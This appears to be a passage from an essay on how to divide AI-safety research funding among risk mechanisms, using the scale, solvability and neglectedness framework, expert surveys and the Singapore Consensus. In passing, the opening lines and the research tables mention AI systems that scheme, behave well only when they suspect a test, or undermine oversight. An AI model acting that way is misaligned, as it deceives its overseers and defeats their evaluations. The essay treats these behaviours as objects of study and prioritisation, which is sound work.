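| Change whether anyone seems to be watching, but keep the scoring the same | Scheming should become more common when nobody seems to be watching |

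Some systems would still be hard to classify. A fitness-seeker games its specification because it has learned to pursue high scores, so it fits both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The last test works only if the system can't tell that researchers have staged the lack of supervision. A careful schemer that suspected a test would behave well, as an aligned system would.

None of these tests would measure organisational failure or race pressure. For those, investigators would have to interview staff and read internal messages as well as the agents' records, to find out what staff knew, what they decided, and whether a deadline or a rival influenced them.

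Identifying the mechanism behind an incident depends on access to models, records and employees, which has varied widely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

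## Should research effort follow the shares?

A funder who believes misalignment accounts for 40% of AI risk might conclude that work on misalignment should receive 40% of the research money. Risk managers in other fields do something similar. According to Saeri and colleagues, organisations that follow ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, rank risks by likelihood and impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

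Funding work on each risk in proportion to its share ignores how much of the risk the money could remove and how much other people already spend on it. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of ageing. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, but many scientists think it would be very hard to do anything about ageing. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor may have little to add.

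### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The framework splits the good done by an extra dollar into three parts:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first part is scale, the second is solvability (or tractability), and the third is neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel, which leaves the quantity that a funder wants to know. For AI risk, a mechanism's share belongs in the first part. Here are two imaginary mechanisms:

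| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk | 40% | 10% |
| Current spending | $200 million | $10 million |
| Part of the mechanism's risk removed by doubling the spending | 2% | 2% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| Part of the total risk removed by the extra $1 million | 0.004% | 0.02% |

The extra money does about five times as much good if it goes to B, although A's share is four times as large. (The last row assumes that a tenth of a doubling achieves a tenth of the effect, which is only roughly true.)

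The other two parts of the formula could easily matter more than the shares. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, problems can differ in solvability by a factor of 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for a much smaller factor, between 100 and 1,000. The shares of AI risk vary less than even that. In the 2020 survey, the median shares for the five named scenarios were almost equal. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more, so the middle half of the answers differed by at most a factor of four. If research on one mechanism is ten times as productive as research on another, that will usually outweigh a disagreement of this size.

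It is hard to tell how neglected each mechanism is. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 35% are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, 19% are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% are about alignment training. But these categories are methods, and each method can address several mechanisms. Interpretability, for example, might expose a scheming model, a wrongly learned goal, or a dangerous ability that terrorists could use.

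Only about 1% of the papers study people, and 0.8% draw on deployed systems. This suggests that organisational failures and structural risk get little attention in this literature. However, 97% of the papers come from machine learning and language-processing venues, so the count probably misses a lot of governance research. It also measures publications rather than money or staff, and companies don't publish everything they do.

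A funder can also make a problem look more promising by defining it narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising part of it. Similarly, "detecting sabotage by coding agents" might beat "misuse" only because someone has compared the most tractable part of one mechanism with the whole of another.

### What a research programme is worth

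Most research affects several mechanisms at once, so it makes more sense to evaluate programmes than mechanisms. A programme's value is the part of the total risk that it removes:

value = Σ (share of mechanism i) × (fraction of mechanism i that the programme removes)

The sum covers every mechanism. Suppose three mechanisms have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and a funder can afford only one of two programmes. The first removes 2% of the risk from the largest mechanism only, which is 0.8% of the total risk. The second removes 1% of the risk from all three, which is 1% of the total.

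| | Calculation | Part of the total risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow programme | 0.40 × 2% | 0.8% |
| Broad programme | 0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 1% | 1.0% |

The broad programme reduces total risk more, even though it is only half as effective against the largest mechanism. To match it, the narrow programme would have to remove 2.5% of the risk from that mechanism. If the total risk of catastrophe is 20%, the narrow programme lowers it by 0.16 percentage points and the broad programme by 0.20.

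Some of the fractions may be negative, for example if an alignment technique makes misuse easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear. If the narrow programme increased the risk from one of the 30% mechanisms by 1%, the programme's value would fall from 0.8% to 0.5%.

Conflicts can arise within alignment research too. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) contrasts researchers who want to prevent AI takeover with those who want systems to behave judiciously in society. The first group worries about systems that are too capable, while the second thinks harm can also come from systems that aren't capable enough. Work that makes a model more competent could therefore help with one problem and worsen the other, and a funder who grouped both under "misalignment" would miss this conflict.

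### Which shares belong in the formula?

The shares in this example sum to 100%, but the right numbers to use are preventable fractions, which can sum to more or less than 100%.

The 100 imaginary catastrophes from the discussion of overlapping causes show why. In 30 of them, a race led a company to release a system too early, and someone then misused it. A programme that removed the race pressure in a tenth of these cases would prevent three catastrophes. The formula correctly gives 3%, because the preventable fraction of race pressure is 30% and 30% × 10% = 3%. If experts had assigned each catastrophe to its last cause, race pressure would have a share of 0% and the programme would look worthless. With the Shapley share of 15%, it would look half as useful as it is.

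Preventable fractions count some catastrophes more than once, but this causes little error when a programme has small and independent effects. Suppose half of all catastrophes required both goal misgeneralization and undetected deception, so that removing either would have prevented them. If a programme independently removed 1% of the cases of each, adding the two reductions would give 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%, while the true reduction would be 50% × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.995%. The error grows as the effects get larger. If the programme removed half of the cases of each, adding the reductions would give 50% instead of the true 37.5%.

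The opposite error occurs when either of two mechanisms would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Each then has a preventable fraction of zero, so the formula assigns a value of zero to a programme that removes both, even though doing so would prevent the catastrophe. Anyone evaluating a very large programme should therefore estimate the total risk with and without it, rather than adding up its effects on separate mechanisms.

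Most surveys of AI risk haven't included questions about preventable fractions. Bensinger's 2021 survey came close with its question about insufficient technical safety research. The answers concern what more research could prevent but don't distinguish between kinds of research.

### Riché and Clarke on the 2020 survey

In March 2023, Maxime Riché tried to derive priorities from the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios. He matched each scenario with a field that would make it less likely, such as alignment or cooperation, and added up the shares. On these assumptions, partial, "naive" alignment was as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem, and improving cooperation was half as important. The results were similar when he allowed some scenarios to happen before others. He asked whether this made sense.

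Sam Clarke, one of the survey's designers, doubted that the shares showed where research effort should go. Respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and research fields didn't correspond to scenarios one to one. For example, Clarke was confident that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought it made little sense to compare abstract fields such as "improving cooperation" and "hard AI alignment", and expected comparisons between specific plans to be much more useful.

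Riché replied that uncertainty was a reason to spread resources over several fields and to improve the estimates. It would be a reason to discard the survey only if better information existed elsewhere. He thought the three scenarios about misaligned AI overlapped little with war and misuse. He agreed that a more precise model would help, but broad comparisons seemed worthwhile to him for now because they took much less work. He then asked whether the survey suggested that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were all within a factor of ten of one another in importance, leaving aside neglectedness and tractability. Clarke didn't answer this in the thread.

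The formula for a programme's value supports Clarke's objection about fields and scenarios. If cooperation reduces the risk from both war and misalignment, matching it with war alone understates its value. But counting both effects makes cooperation more important than Riché estimated, which strengthens his case for taking it seriously.

His narrower claim also holds up fairly well for the group's averages. The mean shares of the named scenarios were almost equal, and overlap would have to distort them enormously to hide a tenfold difference. Many respondents would still disagree, since their own shares were far less even. If the fields are about equally important, the choice among them depends mainly on tractability and neglectedness, which the survey didn't cover.

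Clarke and colleagues designed the survey to inform a different decision, namely which scenarios to analyse in more detail. Shares are more useful for that decision, because a scenario that many experts consider likely but few have examined is a good candidate for study even if nobody knows how to prevent it.

### Where would AI safety leaders put more resources?

A survey can ask people directly how they would change the allocation, rather than inferring their priorities from the shares. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various areas than they do now. Attendees answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and the organisers published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to publication.

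The highest mean score, +0.78, was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps create a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the long-term future rather than only avert disaster, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

The respondents behind the negative score were very worried about AI, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Someone could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still vote to move resources elsewhere, because misalignment already gets so much of the field's attention. One respondent thought all the issues deserved much more support and answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national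 security agencies would probably deal with it, but thought those agencies were a more likely source of an authoritarian takeover.

Opinion on misaligned AI also split by timelines. Respondents who expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving work on it more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall mean was also close to zero. If all 59 respondents answered this question, their scores added up to about −8, so the mean would have been zero if eight people had chosen the next higher option.

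The respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

A critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they already shared particular views. Prominent members of that group had written memos calling for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put these on the reading list. The critic argued that when the organisers then polled the attendees and reported that leaders in the field agreed, they were largely amplifying existing voices. The critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

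One of the organisers accepted part of this. He agreed that the attendees were a selected group, that some talks and popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people had answered after reading them. But the organisers had highlighted only a few memos at the start and soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI did well. He also thought that many respondents had formed their views long before, and had probably completed the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data on this.

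The organisers could check part of this by comparing answers given before and after they released the memos. If support for work on human takeover was just as strong among the early respondents, the reading list can't explain it. The comparison wouldn't show whether the organisers had invited a representative group.

The critic also found the question confusing. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more money for one area means less for another. A score of −0.14 for misaligned takeover would mean different things in the two cases. A clearer question would ask respondents to divide an imaginary $100 million, first as extra money and then as a reallocation of existing spending.

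### Evidence on tractability

Few surveys have asked experts how much progress research could make. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. For importance, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated their agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied each area's two average scores to measure its promise.

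| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
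| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Tests for weapons misuse and tests for scheming have almost the same score, so this ranking gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to the other. It gives more support to testing for dangerous capabilities, which six of the ten most promising areas involve. But the scores are rough, because only three or four people rated most of the areas in the table. A 4 on an agreement scale also doesn't mean twice as much progress as a 2, so the product of the ratings isn't an estimate of risk removed per dollar.

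The experts rated another eight areas as very important but not tractable with this budget. These included securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and working out how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. A funder with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could therefore agree on every mechanism's share of the risk and still be right to choose different projects.

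*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes another way to bring in these considerations. Its researchers collected ideas from experts in interviews and a workshop, then held further interviews to estimate how difficult each project would be. They also looked up how much work was already under way.

The Delphi study of 24 risks provides indirect evidence about tractability, because its experts also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", or cost-effective safeguards. The table compares the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030:

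| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportion of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks that fall the most are not necessarily the most tractable. Mitigations may already be under way for some risks, and risks that start higher have more room to fall. A risk that starts at 8%, for example, can't fall by 10 percentage points as one that starts at 21% can. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

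The last column gives the fall as a proportion, which removes the simplest form of this problem. By this measure, mitigations would reduce the risk from competition the most of the five, and the risk from power centralization the least. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means. The differences among the other three risks are too small to mean much, given how uncertain the probabilities are.

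These figures don't measure what research can achieve. The scenario covers everything that governments and organisations might reasonably do, and Saeri and colleagues kept its description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The team didn't ask what the measures would cost or which ones would work. An expert who expected regulation to slow the race between companies could have predicted a large fall in the risk from competition without thinking that more research was necessary.

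### Spreading the effort

Researchers tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns fall as spending rises. A funder who knew which mechanism offered the best return today therefore shouldn't necessarily put all the money there.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argues that returns to research are often roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's resources brings the same benefit. For example, a field might have as many problems that take one to ten years of work as problems that take ten to a hundred. The harder group takes about ten times as much work to solve, but brings the same benefit if hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. The argument also requires that no single discovery matters far more than all the others, and it can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

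Under this model, the best way to divide a fixed total among mechanisms is:

spending on mechanism i ∝ (share of mechanism i) × (fraction of it removed by doubling the spending)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". If doubling the spending removes the same fraction of the risk from every mechanism, the second term makes no difference and effort should follow the shares. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the best division of the money would be the same. If the second mechanism responded twice as well to extra spending as the others, the best division would be about 31%, 46% and 23%.

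Cotton-Barratt also conjectures, without proof, that people who know how valuable each problem is but not how difficult it is should work on all the problems at once, in proportion to each one's value. If he is right, the simple view is a sensible starting point for anyone who has no idea which mechanism is more tractable.

The rule applies to everyone's spending combined, so a single funder needs to know what the others are doing. Suppose the best division is 40%, 30% and 30%, but the field currently spends 70%, 20% and 10%. An extra dollar then does about five times as much good on the third mechanism as on the first, since (30/10) / (40/70) = 5.25. A funder who followed the shares and split a small sum 40%, 30% and 30% would do only about half as much good as one who gave it all to the third mechanism.

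The proportions also have to come from estimates of risk, not from votes. A mechanism that every expert ranks first may still account for only 40% of the risk. If the mechanisms are equally tractable, it should get 40% of the budget under this model, not all of it.

Funders can also spread money too thinly. The first million dollars towards vaccinating billions of people may achieve almost nothing, because nobody can make or distribute that many doses for that amount. The research areas that experts considered intractable at $10 million may have the same problem. A small funder might do more good by choosing one manageable project than by giving a little to research on each mechanism.

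### Paying for better estimates

Research that improves the estimates can be worth funding, but only if the results could change what people do. Suppose a funder has to choose between two mechanisms. One has a preventable fraction of 60% and the other 20%, but she thinks each is equally likely to be the larger. Her programme will remove 5% of whichever mechanism she chooses. If she guesses, she will remove an expected 5% × 40% = 2% of the total risk. If she knew which mechanism was larger, she could remove 5% × 60% = 3%.

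If the programme's effect were proportional to its budget, she could spend up to a third of the money on finding out which mechanism was larger and still do no worse than by guessing. A study that identified the larger mechanism only 75% of the time would be worth up to a fifth of the budget. But if she were already sure which mechanism was larger, and unsure only whether its preventable fraction was 50% or 60%, she should spend nothing on finding out, because the answer wouldn't change her choice.

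Clarke and colleagues thought the disagreement in their survey made this kind of research valuable. They admitted that the disagreement might also mean the questions are hard, since experts still disagreed after some attempts to resolve them. On balance, they expected easy progress because so few people had tried.

Researchers can also learn how solvable a problem is by trying to solve it. 80,000 Hours notes that a problem nobody has worked on might turn out to be much more solvable than people think. A small project on a neglected mechanism could therefore be worthwhile even if it probably won't reduce the risk much directly, because other funders could learn from a success where to put more money.

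Some of the budget should also go to mechanisms nobody has listed. In the 2020 survey, "other scenarios" had a mean share of 25%, but a funder who divides all her money among the named mechanisms will spend nothing on the others. Researchers can't design a defence against a specific danger they haven't thought of, but funders can pay them to look for new dangers, as Clarke and colleagues recommend, or pay for measures that would help whatever the cause.

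Unlisted causes strengthen the case for broad programmes. If they account for a quarter of the risk, and the three mechanisms from the earlier example keep their relative proportions, those mechanisms' shares become 30%, 22.5% and 22.5%. The narrow programme then removes only 2% × 30% = 0.6% of the total risk. A broad programme that reduces every cause by 1%, including the unlisted ones, still removes 1% of the total.

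### How the Singapore Consensus sets priorities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets priorities without using shares of risk. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. The writing team synthesized existing proposals, largely from the International AI Safety Report and other recent agendas. They sent the draft to a steering committee and to the participants of a conference in Singapore in May 2026, then revised it over several rounds of comments until it covered points of broad agreement.

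The agenda groups research by where it would stop a harm. Risk assessment comes first, then methods for developing trustworthy systems, then monitoring and control after a system is in use. The 2026 edition makes societal resilience a separate fourth area, because a rise in misuse incidents and malfunctions showed that prevention alone wasn't enough. Resilience includes repairing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of this work would help whether a person or an AI system was responsible for an attack.

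Recent events also shape priorities. The contributors singled out misuse, which has increased sharply, and models that anyone can download, which they estimated to be three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also emphasised systems that can recognise tests or undermine oversight. Recent incidents are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, but the agenda partly compensates by including research on loss of control and broad searches for unknown risks before release.

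Tractability also matters. For child safety, Casper and Mindermann report that the science is fairly mature and the main obstacles are common standards and adoption, so more basic research might add little. They also highlight work that rival companies and countries can share without losing much competitive advantage, such as agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Estimates of each risk's share would not show where such cooperation is possible, since rivals may be much more willing to cooperate on one risk than on another of equal size.

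Seeking consensus may disadvantage mechanisms that experts disagree about. If a quarter of participants thought scheming was most of the risk and the rest thought it negligible, its average share would be substantial, but a draft limited to points of broad agreement might give it little space. The agenda does cover the concealment of misalignment, so this hasn't happened to scheming, but it could happen to less familiar mechanisms.

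The agenda also leaves out AI policy research, which is close to the work that leaders surveyed in February most wanted to expand. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that better technical methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability, because developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods that already existed.
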